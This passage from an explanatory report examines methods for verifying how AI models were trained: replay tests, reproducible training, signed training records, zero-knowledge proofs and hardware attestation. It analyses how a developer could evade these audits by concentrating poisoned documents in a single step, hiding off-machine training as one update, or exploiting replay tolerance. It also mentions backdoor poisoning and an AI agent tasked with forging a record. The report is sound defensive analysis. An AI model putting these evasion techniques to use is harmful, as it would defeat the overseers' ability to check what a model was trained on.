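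Their first defence takes away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every training document, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents and ∘ means joining end to end. Public random number generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The number r lets an honest developer try several runs on the same data.

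If the developer later changes one character in one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. To pass off a harmless dataset as the real one, the developer would need one whose seed happened to lead to the same finished weights. Choi and colleagues argue that the developer could find such a dataset only by guessing. Their argument is informal and assumes that training from different random starts rarely ends at the same weights.

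The seed also stops a developer from writing documents that push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment, because the developer cannot know when each document will be used. But the developer must have its data ready before training, which rules out reinforcement learning. If the data arrives in large instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each.

### A test that needs no retraining

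Models predict text that they have just learned from slightly better than similar text they have never seen. Choi and colleagues use this effect to check the claimed order of the data. Their measure of how well a model with weights W has memorised a document d is:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so M is higher when the model predicts d unusually well. Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.2 at one checkpoint and the loss on a helicopter manual is 3.1, which makes M 0.1. At the next checkpoint, the average is still 3.2 but the loss on the manual is 2.8, so M rises to 0.4. This suggests that the developer trained on the manual between the two checkpoints.

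One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. If the claimed order is false, about half of the documents from an interval should show a larger rise than the median for the whole dataset. The probability that at least 75 out of 100 would do so by chance is less than one in a million.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Memorisation of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and the effect was clearer in larger models. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

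The test takes little compute compared with training. For each interval, the verifier computes losses for 1 per cent of the documents at two checkpoints, and for two comparison samples of the same size. Choi and colleagues assume that computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training on the same document, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for training. This excludes replay, and replaying just one of the 18 intervals in the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6 per cent.

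The test detected records that joined two different runs, records with invented checkpoints, and cases where the developer had skipped even 5 per cent of the data in an interval. But it cannot find extra data, because the verifier does not know which documents to test. To find extra data, Choi and colleagues looked for intervals in which the weights moved unusually far, then repeated the training for those intervals. This worked when they added 5 per cent of computer code to one interval of ordinary text. The code was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

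The researchers who proposed the method report that it cannot yet detect a backdoor or the use of a few copyrighted works. The verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights, and hardware that can repeat part of the training run.

### What exact repetition costs

Forgers exploited the tolerance for small differences between the original training run and its replay. Several teams have therefore tried to make training repeat exactly, down to the last bit, which would remove the need for a tolerance. This looked unpromising in 2021, when Jia and colleagues found that turning on the standard software's repeatable mode reduced the error over a full run by less than half for one network and not at all for another.

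Since then, exact repetition on the same type of chip has become practical, and *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry. It is slower mainly because the chip must add numbers in a fixed order instead of as they arrive. In attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, the fixed order can cut throughput by up to 38 per cent in one widely used program and 25 per cent in its successor, according to *FoldAttention*. The scheduling method in *DASH* recovers part of the lost throughput.

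Xia and colleagues measured the slowdown for a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Fixing the order made each step between 13 and 77 per cent longer, depending on the model and the length of the texts. Hashing the state and recording the commitment added less than 1 per cent more. With these changes, they replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit. The replay needed the same type of chip and the same software.

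A verifier without the developer's chips needs a method that gives the same results on different hardware. *Verde* (2025) presents a software library that performs each operation in the same order on every supported chip. Donaghy and colleagues used it to pre-train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash. Training this way cost about five times as much as with optimised standard software, but the team expects to reduce the difference.

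Donaghy and colleagues hope that volunteers will together check every step, leaving no gaps for a developer to exploit. This would take many volunteers, because the run occupied 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, and repeating it at the same efficiency would take one such GPU more than three and a half years. Until volunteers have checked every step, the final hash identifies the run that the team claims to have made but does not prove that each step followed from the last. The scheme also requires publishing all the data, which few commercial developers would accept.

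In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and order their sums, and reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This shifts the extra work from the developer to the verifier, so the developer can keep using its fastest software. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but a verifier would still need to reproduce the remaining operations and the way the developer combined results from many chips.

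Exact repetition could also help with reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers on two open-source projects have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, including the text that the model generates to train on. The developer could then commit to the starting weights, the tasks, the code and the random seed, and a verifier could regenerate the rest of the training data.

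### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma have the developer's own machine do the replay. A checking program runs alongside the training program and produces a signed record. The verifier examines only this record and the finished model, so it doesn't need the training data or a large computer.

For each training step, the checking program does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights and optimiser state, along with hashes of the batch of data.
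2. It lets the training program carry out the step, then records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It draws a random number based on everything recorded so far. With a probability of 1 per cent, it repeats the step from the same starting point, using training code that the developer registered in advance, and compares the results.
4. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one by a hash and replaces its signing key.

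The developer cannot limit cheating to the steps that won't be replayed, because the program records the outcome of each step before it draws the number that selects steps for replay. The developer also cannot hide documents inside the registered code, because the program measures the code's size.

Saving a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the fingerprint has to be small. The checking program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with few columns and hashes the product. If a row of the weight matrix has 4,096 numbers and the random matrix has 40 columns, that row of the product has only 40 numbers. To alter the row without changing the fingerprint, someone would have to make the alterations cancel out in all 40. Liu and Sharma prove that, in exact arithmetic, this almost always requires changing at least 41 weights, so changing only a few would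 almost always change the fingerprint.

They also took a finished model with 100 million weights and tried to adjust the weights so that its behaviour changed on chosen texts but its fingerprint stayed the same. The fingerprint revealed the alteration in every case they report.

An examiner may want to check that a passage was in the training data (an inclusion query) or absent from it (an exclusion query). To support both, the checking program hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch, where L is fixed in advance. To check whether a model was trained on a set of test questions, for example, the examiner hashes the questions in the same way and searches the record. A match shows that the developer declared the passage as training data. If there is no match, the passage was absent, provided that the record covers all the training.

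Such a search finds only exact copies. It would miss a question with one word changed in every run of L tokens, and it cannot test a passage shorter than L tokens. The scheme also does not cover what the starting weights already contain, so an exclusion query applies only to the recorded run.

The published hashes may reveal more than intended. Neighbouring runs of tokens share all but two of their tokens, and Liu and Sharma's formula is simple enough for the shared part to cancel out. With their vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, that leaves about 10 billion possible pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all and gradually recover the text. Hashing each value again with a standard hash function would prevent this.

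Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, which they split across two GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This overhead is much lower than that of making a run repeatable on any chip, but the largest model had less than a third as many weights as the smaller Olmo 3 model.

### The proof and the program it relies on

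Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false steps passes with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the highest chance that any single false step goes undetected. In the worst case, ε is extremely close to 1. If a cheater finds a change that affects neither the fingerprint nor the optimiser state, the replay can detect it only by comparing one weight chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion weights and a fingerprint 40 columns wide, the guaranteed chance of catching such a step is about one in 5 billion.

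Real cheating should be much easier to catch, because training on an undeclared batch normally changes both the fingerprint and the optimiser state. The chance of detection is then the chance of replay, which is 1 per cent per step. The experiments support this figure, but the proof does not guarantee it against every possible cheat.

The proof also assumes that the checking program runs as written, which is a big assumption because the developer controls the computer it runs on. In theory, the program could supply a cryptographic proof of its own execution. In the working system, Liu and Sharma instead obfuscate the program's core, scrambling the code so that the developer cannot easily alter it or read its secret keys. They assume that the developer cannot imitate this core, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. They call this an engineering assumption, and no theorem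 supports it.

Their evidence that the assumption holds is thin. They asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to use the program to produce a valid but false record, and it failed after eight hours of work. They did not commission a full professional audit. A government with data to hide could have a team of specialists work on the problem for months, and if the team extracted the main signing key, it could sign a record of a training run that never happened. The scrambled program may well be enough for researchers comparing models on a public leaderboard, the use that Liu and Sharma emphasise, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states.

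Their rules may also be too strict for large runs. Any abandoned run counts as a failure, so that a developer can't keep restarting until it gets a favorable result by chance. Donaghy and colleagues completed OPEN-1B in seven segments because of engineering problems, so a verifier who applied the rule literally would have rejected an honest run.

### What a 1 per cent sample misses

Suppose that nobody can tamper with the checking program and that replay always exposes a false step. If the program replays each step independently with a probability of 1 per cent, a developer who cheats in k steps escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ.

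| False steps | Chance of escaping | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 250 | 8% | 92% |
| 460 | 1% | 99% |

A developer who cheats in one step has the same 99 per cent chance of escaping detection whether the run has 1,000 steps or 1.4 million.

The chance of catching the developer depends on the number of false steps, not on the amount of hidden data, and one step can hold a lot of data. OPEN-1B was trained on 4.7 million tokens per step for most of its training. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would fill less than a tenth of one step's batch. The check catches the developer 92 per cent of the time if it hides one document in each of 250 steps, but 1 per cent of the time if it puts all 250 in the same step.

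This seems to contradict Liu and Sharma, who report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning with 1 per cent of steps replayed, but they spread the hidden data evenly over the run. At one hidden document per step, 500 documents would give a 99.3 per cent chance of detection. Their measured rates closely match the theory, as does the 1 per cent chance of catching a single bad batch.

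It would be wrong to assume that the hidden data is spread evenly, however, because the developer or insider hiding it may control what goes into each batch and would have every reason to concentrate it. One dense batch may teach a model less than the same documents spread across the run, and Souly and colleagues spread theirs out. But a cautious developer could use ten batches and still escape detection 90 per cent of the time.

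The developer could hide weeks of training on forbidden data in a single false step. It could copy the weights to another computer, train them there and then put them back as if they were the result of an ordinary step. Under Liu and Sharma's theorem, this is one invalid update. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* warned in 2020 of a similar trick, in which the developer understates how many steps it took between two checkpoints. A verifier can look for intervals in which the weights moved too far, but the developer might disguise the jump by also altering the neighbouring checkpoints. In the paper's example, the verifier replays 50 of 2,500 intervals, and a developer who falsifies five of them escapes detection about 90 per cent of the time.

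### Aiming the checks

The chance of catching false steps rises only slowly as a verifier replays more of the run. A verifier that samples steps at random must replay 90 per cent of the run to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a single false step. If five steps in a run of 100 are false, Xia and colleagues calculate that it must replay 37 to have the same chance of catching at least one.

They try to reduce this number by focusing the checks on unusual steps. The developer records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, then seals the record before the verifier draws its sample. The verifier takes most of the sample from the 15 per cent of steps with the most unusual figures and the rest from the whole run. The choice within each group is partly random, which avoids the flaw in proof of learning that let a forger work out in advance which steps the verifier would check.

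The approach sped up the detection of one kind of cheating but slowed the detection of another. When the developer quadrupled the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) in five steps out of 100, the verifier needed 12 checks instead of 37 and took about half as long. When the developer instead skipped five updates, none of which looked unusual, the verifier needed 46 checks and took 38 per cent longer than with random sampling.

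Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier would not know. The developer also supplies the figures that guide the search and could smooth them to hide a bad step, although replaying that step would expose the false figures. None of Xia and colleagues' tests on real training runs involved undeclared data, so it is unclear whether a concentrated batch of poisoned data would stand out.

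Checking can also take a large share of the time that training took. In a trial on a model with 7 billion weights, 100 steps of training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145 seconds. The audit stopped at the eighth of ten chosen steps because the developer had reported a weight change of zero for a step that had changed the weights. By then it had replayed 34 steps, since each check has to start from the last checkpoint before the chosen step and work forward.

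Sampling limits how much data the developer has to reveal, because the verifier sees only the batches it replays. For a large model, that is still a lot of data. One per cent of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training data, for example, is 59 billion tokens.

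## Proving training without revealing the data: zero-knowledge proofs

Few commercial developers would show a verifier 59 billion tokens of their training data, and a military laboratory almost certainly wouldn't. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could keep its data and weights secret and still convince the verifier that the weights came from the data. In principle, the proof could cover every training step, so the developer couldn't hide anything in unchecked steps. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

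### From a training step to a proof

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and the developer trains it on a single example with input x = 2 and correct answer y = 10. The model multiplies the input by the weight and predicts 6, which is too low. The training step then consists of four calculations, with a learning rate of 1/8:

- Prediction: p = w × x = 6
- Error: e = p − y = −4
- Gradient: g = e × x = −8
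- New weight: w′ = w − g/8 = 4

To prove this step without revealing any of the numbers, the developer does the following:

1. It commits to the old weight, the example and the new weight. If the example comes from a large dataset, the developer also proves that it belongs under the dataset's Merkle root.
2. It rewrites the calculations as equations, called constraints: p = wx, e = p − y, g = ex and 8(w − w′) = g. If the new weight is false, at least one of these equations fails.
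3. It produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy all the constraints.
4. It sends the proof to the verifier, who checks it against the commitments.

A real training step has trillions of constraints, so the verifier needs a way to check them together. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a developer prove the total of a very long list of numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to matrix multiplication, where every number in the result is a sum of products.

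Take the list 1, 2, 3, 5, which the developer says adds up to 11. The developer labels the four numbers f(0,0), f(0,1), f(1,0) and f(1,1), and finds a formula that fits them: f(a,b) = 1 + 2a + b + ab. The two sides then proceed in rounds:

1. The developer adds f(a,0) and f(a,1) and sends the result, 3 + 5a. The verifier tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value, say a = 4, for which 3 + 5a is 23. The developer sends f(4,b) = 9 + 5b. The verifier tries b = 0 and b = 1 and gets 9 + 14 = 23.
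3. The verifier picks b = 7, for which 9 + 5b is 44, and asks the developer to open its commitment to f at that one point. The opened value is also 44, so the verifier accepts.

If the developer had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random point. The developer would then have to lie again in the next round, and the opening at the end would expose it. In real systems, the verifier chooses from at least two billion possible values, so a false claim is very unlikely to go undetected. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a list of a billion numbers needs about 30.

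The basic protocol reveals some values of f, so zero-knowledge versions hide these with commitments too. The developer can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages so far. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

Language models also use functions that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials. For these, Liao and colleagues have the developer prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table. To cover a whole run, the developer links the steps so that each starts with the weights the previous one produced, then folds the proofs into one.

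Some products sold as zero-knowledge may not hide anything. Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency business often use the term for proofs that are merely short. A short proof saves the verifier time, but a developer with secret data should ask whether it also conceals the data.

### Why training costs more to prove than an answer

A model produces an answer in one forward pass, which turns an input into a prediction. A training step adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an update to every trainable weight. Every matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). The paper reports that the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model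 with 13 billion weights. The smaller Olmo 3 model needed 1.4 million training steps, each on about 4 million tokens.

Rounding causes a second problem. Proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, but training chips use floating-point numbers and round nearly every result. Most systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The difference hardly matters for a single answer from the model, but over a long training run the proved calculation would drift to different weights from the developer's. The developer could train in fixed-point arithmetic instead, but would lose much of the speed of its chips.

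The constraints can also reveal trade secrets. Balan and colleagues point out that the constraints specify the model's architecture and training method, even when the data and weights stay hidden. They suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue a certificate.

### Systems that prove full training updates

Early work focused on very simple models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues defined the goal as proving that a committed model resulted from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practical demonstration by Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Garg and colleagues also proposed that the developer prove it holds valid signatures on its data, so that one proof could support claims about both the data's origin and its use. The helicopter developer could show that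 it trained on manuals signed by the manufacturer without revealing them.

Two later systems handle neural networks. zkDL, also from 2023, takes under a second to prove an update on a batch of 64 examples for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, combines the proofs of successive updates so that the verifier does not have to check each one. It takes about 15 minutes to prove one update to VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 1.4 million updates in sequence would take 40 years, and each Olmo 3 update involves far more arithmetic than a VGG-11 update.

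Proofs for small networks don't necessarily save the verifier much work. Balan and colleagues describe VeriML, which proves a random selection of training steps. For a small image classifier, producing a proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took 1.2 seconds, while the training calculation itself took 1.5 seconds. A verifier with access to the data could have repeated the calculation almost as easily, so the main benefit was privacy.

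Once a developer has proved how it trained a model, it can answer further questions about the hidden data. With a system called ZKAUDIT, it can prove the result of any agreed calculation on the committed data or model. A copyright audit cost $108, and a more demanding audit, which examined how the model would have differed with other training data, cost $8,456. An examiner could use the same approach to ask whether a particular article was in the training set, without the developer having to publish hashes of short passages, which Training Witnesses requires.

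### Fine-tuning a finished model

A developer can reduce the work by proving only the fine-tuning of an existing model. Both main systems use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. If these are 8 numbers wide (the rank), the developer trains 65,536 new weights and leaves the original 16.8 million frozen.

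Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the proving time at about 250 seconds per step on one data-centre GPU, so a thousand steps would take about three days. LoRA reduces the proving work by less than the small number of new weights suggests, because the calculation still has to pass through the frozen model in both directions.

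*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a more complete procedure. Before training, the developer publishes the dataset's root, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules. For each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the dataset and that the update followed the rules. The developer can also hide which examples were in each batch, which adds about 6 per cent to the proving time, and can prove that the mix of data stayed within set limits, for example that no more than 5 per cent of the examples were medical.

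The reported time and storage requirements are low. For texts of 2,048 tokens, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with additions of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. The proof of a single step took up 220 kilobytes. The final proof took up 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in 181 milliseconds. The fixed-point arithmetic made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent.

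These figures need confirmation. The paper does not name the model or give its size, so the proving times mean little. It also reports results for epochs (single passes through the data) of 10,000 steps, but one pass through its main set of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, would take only 3,125 steps.

The procedure also accepts any new weight within a small tolerance of the correct value. The paper reports that attempts to exploit this tolerance failed because the proof enforces it at every step. But small errors can still add up over thousands of steps, and forgers defeated proof of learning by exploiting its tolerance.

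The smaller version of the proof relies on elliptic curves, so the weaknesses behind the NSA's December warning might let an attacker forge it. The researchers also tested a type of proof that usually relies on hash functions instead. That proof was larger, at 5.7 megabytes, but the extra size is a minor drawback for a record that has to stay convincing for decades.

Even a perfect proof of fine-tuning does not cover the earlier training of the model that the developer started from.

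### Proofs that leave out the training

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, reduce the computation by not proving the training steps. In their main example, a doctor asks a model about the breast cancer patients of a particular hospital, whose authorities have approved and signed a dataset of patient records. The doctor receives the answer with a proof that ties it to a committed model and the approved dataset. The system produces the proof in less than a second and reveals neither the records nor the weights.

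The researchers say that this gives a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data. They also say that their method works however the developer trained the model, which is hard to reconcile with that guarantee. Suppose the helicopter developer trains on hobbyist forums, then commits to the signed manuals and to the resulting weights, and links the two commitments. The signature and both commitments are genuine. To distinguish this model from one trained on the manuals, the proof would have to include the training calculation or some test for traces of the manuals in the weights.

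Without either, only the developer's declaration links the model to the dataset. It supports the claim of origin, since a recognised authority signed the data, and it stops the developer from later naming a different dataset, but it does not show that the model was trained on the dataset. A signed certificate would do the same, but would not hide the dataset from verifiers.

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, also leaves training out of the proof, but it makes a weaker claim. The developer commits to its finished weights before an auditor chooses the test passages, so it cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those passages. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times do not depend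 on the length of the training run.

The proof does not use the training data, despite the "proof of training" in the system's name. Anyone who trained a model with the same weights on different data could produce the same result. The method could still provide indirect evidence about the data, because an auditor could ask for proofs of the loss at two checkpoints and apply Choi and colleagues' memorisation test without seeing the weights. However, the auditor would need the documents, and the proof uses a rounded copy of the weights, which could obscure small differences in loss.

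A customer who supplies the data can get similar evidence without cryptography. In a method called vTune, the customer plants harmless backdoors in the data before sending it to the developer for fine-tuning. If the finished model responds to the triggers, the developer probably used the data. Balan and colleagues caution that vTune doesn't show how the developer fine-tuned the model and that a dishonest developer might defeat it.

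| System | What the proof shows | Tested on | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A training update | Network with 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen | A chain of training updates | VGG-11 image classifier | About 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning update | Language models with up to 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per update |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A complete fine-tuning run | Unnamed language model | 17 to 31 seconds per update |
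| ZKPROV | The developer tied the model to an approved dataset | Language models | Under 1 second |
| zkLLMPoT | How well a finished model predicts chosen text | Language models with up to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |

### A design for the largest training runs

None of these systems comes close to proving the pre-training of a leading model. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that doing so would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could cut the developer's extra cost to between 2 and 10 per cent. They calculated this for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but nobody has built the system.

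The design combines a prior commitment, independent observation of the computers and proofs of randomly chosen calculations:

1. The developer writes a precise specification of a training step, including the model's layers, the order in which the chips add numbers and the way the program picks each batch. It publishes one hash that covers the specification, the dataset's root and the root of the starting weights.
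2. The auditor picks some training examples at random. The developer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the commitment to a calculation that the developer really performed.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer adds the hashes to a chain. Separate devices hash the traffic between the computers.
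4. When the record is complete, the auditor signs its last entry and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer must prove.
5. The developer repeats the selected calculations and supplies the results to a checking program, which compares them with the recorded hashes and tests the arithmetic. The output is a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

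The checking program is public and works for any model. It takes the specification as a secret input, so the auditor sees only a hash of the architecture. This removes the problem that Balan and colleagues identified, although the auditor can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

To answer a challenge, the developer needs the weights from the challenged step. One copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights from the most recent 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. For older steps, the developer has to keep regular checkpoints and be able to repeat the training from them exactly. If the developer cannot produce a requested result, the auditor treats this as a failure and does not pick another step.

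### Watching the network

A developer that keeps its own records could invent a complete set of hashes for a training run that never took place. But the computers training a large model have to exchange results at every step, and an auditor who has recorded that traffic with the devices on the network can check the developer's hashes against it.

In the stronger version, the auditor owns the devices, called network taps, and installs them on the cables. In the weaker version, programmable network cards already in the computers do the hashing and sign the results, so the auditor must trust the cards' manufacturer and software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see the cards as a way to start early but think an agreement between powerful opponents would need the taps.

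Neither version can monitor traffic between the chips inside one computer. The taps would also have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has yet built an open, formally verified device that does so. Even with such a device, the auditor would have to match the bytes on the cable to numbers in the model, but the communication software arranges those bytes differently depending on its settings and has no stable public format for them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as one of the three most important problems to solve.

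### What 4,605 checks can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point calculation that the chips actually performed. Their checking program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and tests whether the chip rounded correctly. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

Rounding also rules out a useful shortcut for checking that a matrix C is the product of A and B. A verifier can normally choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. If the arithmetic is exact, a single wrong number in C almost always makes the two results differ. But rounding usually makes them differ even when C is right, because the additions happen in a different order. The checking program therefore recomputes only a random sample of the numbers in C.

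If a fraction f of the numbers are false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)ᵏ. The proposed sample is k = 4,605. One multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, for a text of 2,048 tokens, produces 33.6 million numbers:

| Share of numbers that are false | False numbers | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | About 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 1% |
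| 0.01% | 3,360 | 63% |

The auditor is practically certain to detect the falsification in the first row, but a developer who falsifies 3,360 numbers is more likely than not to escape detection. Reducing the chance of a miss in the last row to 10⁻²⁰ would require about 460,000 checks and a hundred times as much work. The older fixed-point systems catch a single wrong number almost every time, but they check a different calculation from the one the chips performed.

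Small falsehoods matter for training data. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,680 tokens. If a developer slipped one into a batch of 4 million tokens and then trained honestly on the result, the only false link would be between the declared batch and the input to the model's first layer, where about 0.04 per cent of the numbers would be wrong. An auditor that made all 4,605 checks there would still miss the document about 14 per cent of the time.

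As with replay, the auditor is much more likely to miss the document by never examining that step. An auditor who checks 1,000 of 1.4 million steps at random has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of picking the right one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their method as a way of detecting widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of all steps were false, 1,000 random challenges would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of missing them all.

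The method detects large amounts of undeclared data much more easily than small amounts. Seven random checks of the training inputs would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a developer that had trained on twice the declared amount. By the same formula, a 99 per cent chance of finding any of 250 extra documents among 3.87 billion would require about 71 million checks.

### Limits that apply during training

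The developer can also commit to limits before training, such as a maximum amount of computation or number of steps. It could promise not to use reinforcement learning, or to keep the share of documents flagged by a public filter below a certain level. Each proof then includes a running total. If the total exceeds the limit, the developer can't produce a valid proof.

Limits on computation are the easiest to enforce. A larger model would not fit the committed weights, and the network taps would record any extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run. Limits on content are harder to enforce, because the program has to run the filter on a sample of documents and estimate the share of flagged documents in the whole dataset. A limit of 1 per cent would also allow tens of millions of flagged documents in a dataset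 the size of Olmo 3's.

### What the estimates include

Most of the fall from a 500,000-fold increase to between 2 and 10 per cent comes from proving much less, rather than from better cryptography. The 2 to 10 per cent covers the developer's overhead for making the training repeatable and hashing the intermediate results, but not the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 very small challenges, 600 medium-sized ones and 10 proofs of an entire step, for a total of $326,000.

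Proving one full training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving every step of an example run with 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, and each proof would still check only a sample of the numbers.

The estimate also assumes a training step with only 2,048 tokens. The change to each weight depends on a sum over every token in the batch. With a batch of 4 million tokens, those sums would be nearly 2,000 times as long, and by the same formula, proving the full step would take about 17 days. The developer could prove only a small part of the batch instead, but a false calculation elsewhere in the batch might then go undetected.

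The estimate of the developer's own overhead is based partly on measurements. Making training repeatable added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the training time of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, with the largest increase for the longest texts. The overhead from hashing is a projection. Developers of the largest models usually also split individual matrix multiplications among several chips, and the estimate leaves out the effect of making communication between those chips repeatable. Existing methods cut the speed of that communication by 64 to 89 per cent, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially written software to remove most of the loss.

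The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would mean the middle of 2029. Researchers would first have to make progress on thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass. zkDL did this for a model with 10 million weights, and the paper credits VeriLoRA with doing it for a model with 13 billion, so the paper is wrong to state in one passage that nobody has done it for a model with a million weights or more. Later, the paper makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved the backward pass of a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that training chips use, which is consistent with the earlier work. If such a proof turns out to be impractical, the researchers say they would have to redesign the system.

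Hardware errors are another open problem. A training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might contain between 100 and 1,000 unnoticed errors, each of which would make an honest developer's training step look false. If the auditor excuses such errors, a dishonest developer can try to pass off its alterations as hardware errors.

The basic design also does not yet cover several common ways of training: reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the best-known Chinese open-weight models, are mixture-of-experts models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all of these can be added later. They prefer this route to building special verification chips, which they expect to take six to ten years and to leave every government dependent on a few manufacturers.

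## Using trusted hardware to vouch for a training run

Developers can get a signed account of a training run without waiting for special verification chips. Many processors already on sale can record which software they loaded and sign the record. If that software also hashes the training data while reading it, the signature can tie a dataset to the finished weights.

### What each device measures and signs

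A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip on the motherboard of most servers. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to the TPM. The TPM stores the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ∘ hash of the next component)

Altering a component changes every later value of the register, as in an append-only log. On request, the TPM signs the register's contents. But the TPM does not protect running programs, so someone who controls the machine may still be able to alter them after they are measured.

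A secure enclave protects software from the rest of the machine it runs on. With Intel's SGX, the processor hashes a single application as it loads, keeps it in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, and signs the hash. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do the same for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a developer can run ordinary training software inside it.

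A confidential-computing GPU extends the protected area to the chip that does most of the training. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. These measurements do not cover the training data.

### One attested run from start to finish

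Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combined an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU into a system that attests to training. If the helicopter developer used it, the run would go like this:

1. The host computer launches a virtual machine that contains the training program. The processor hashes the machine's image.
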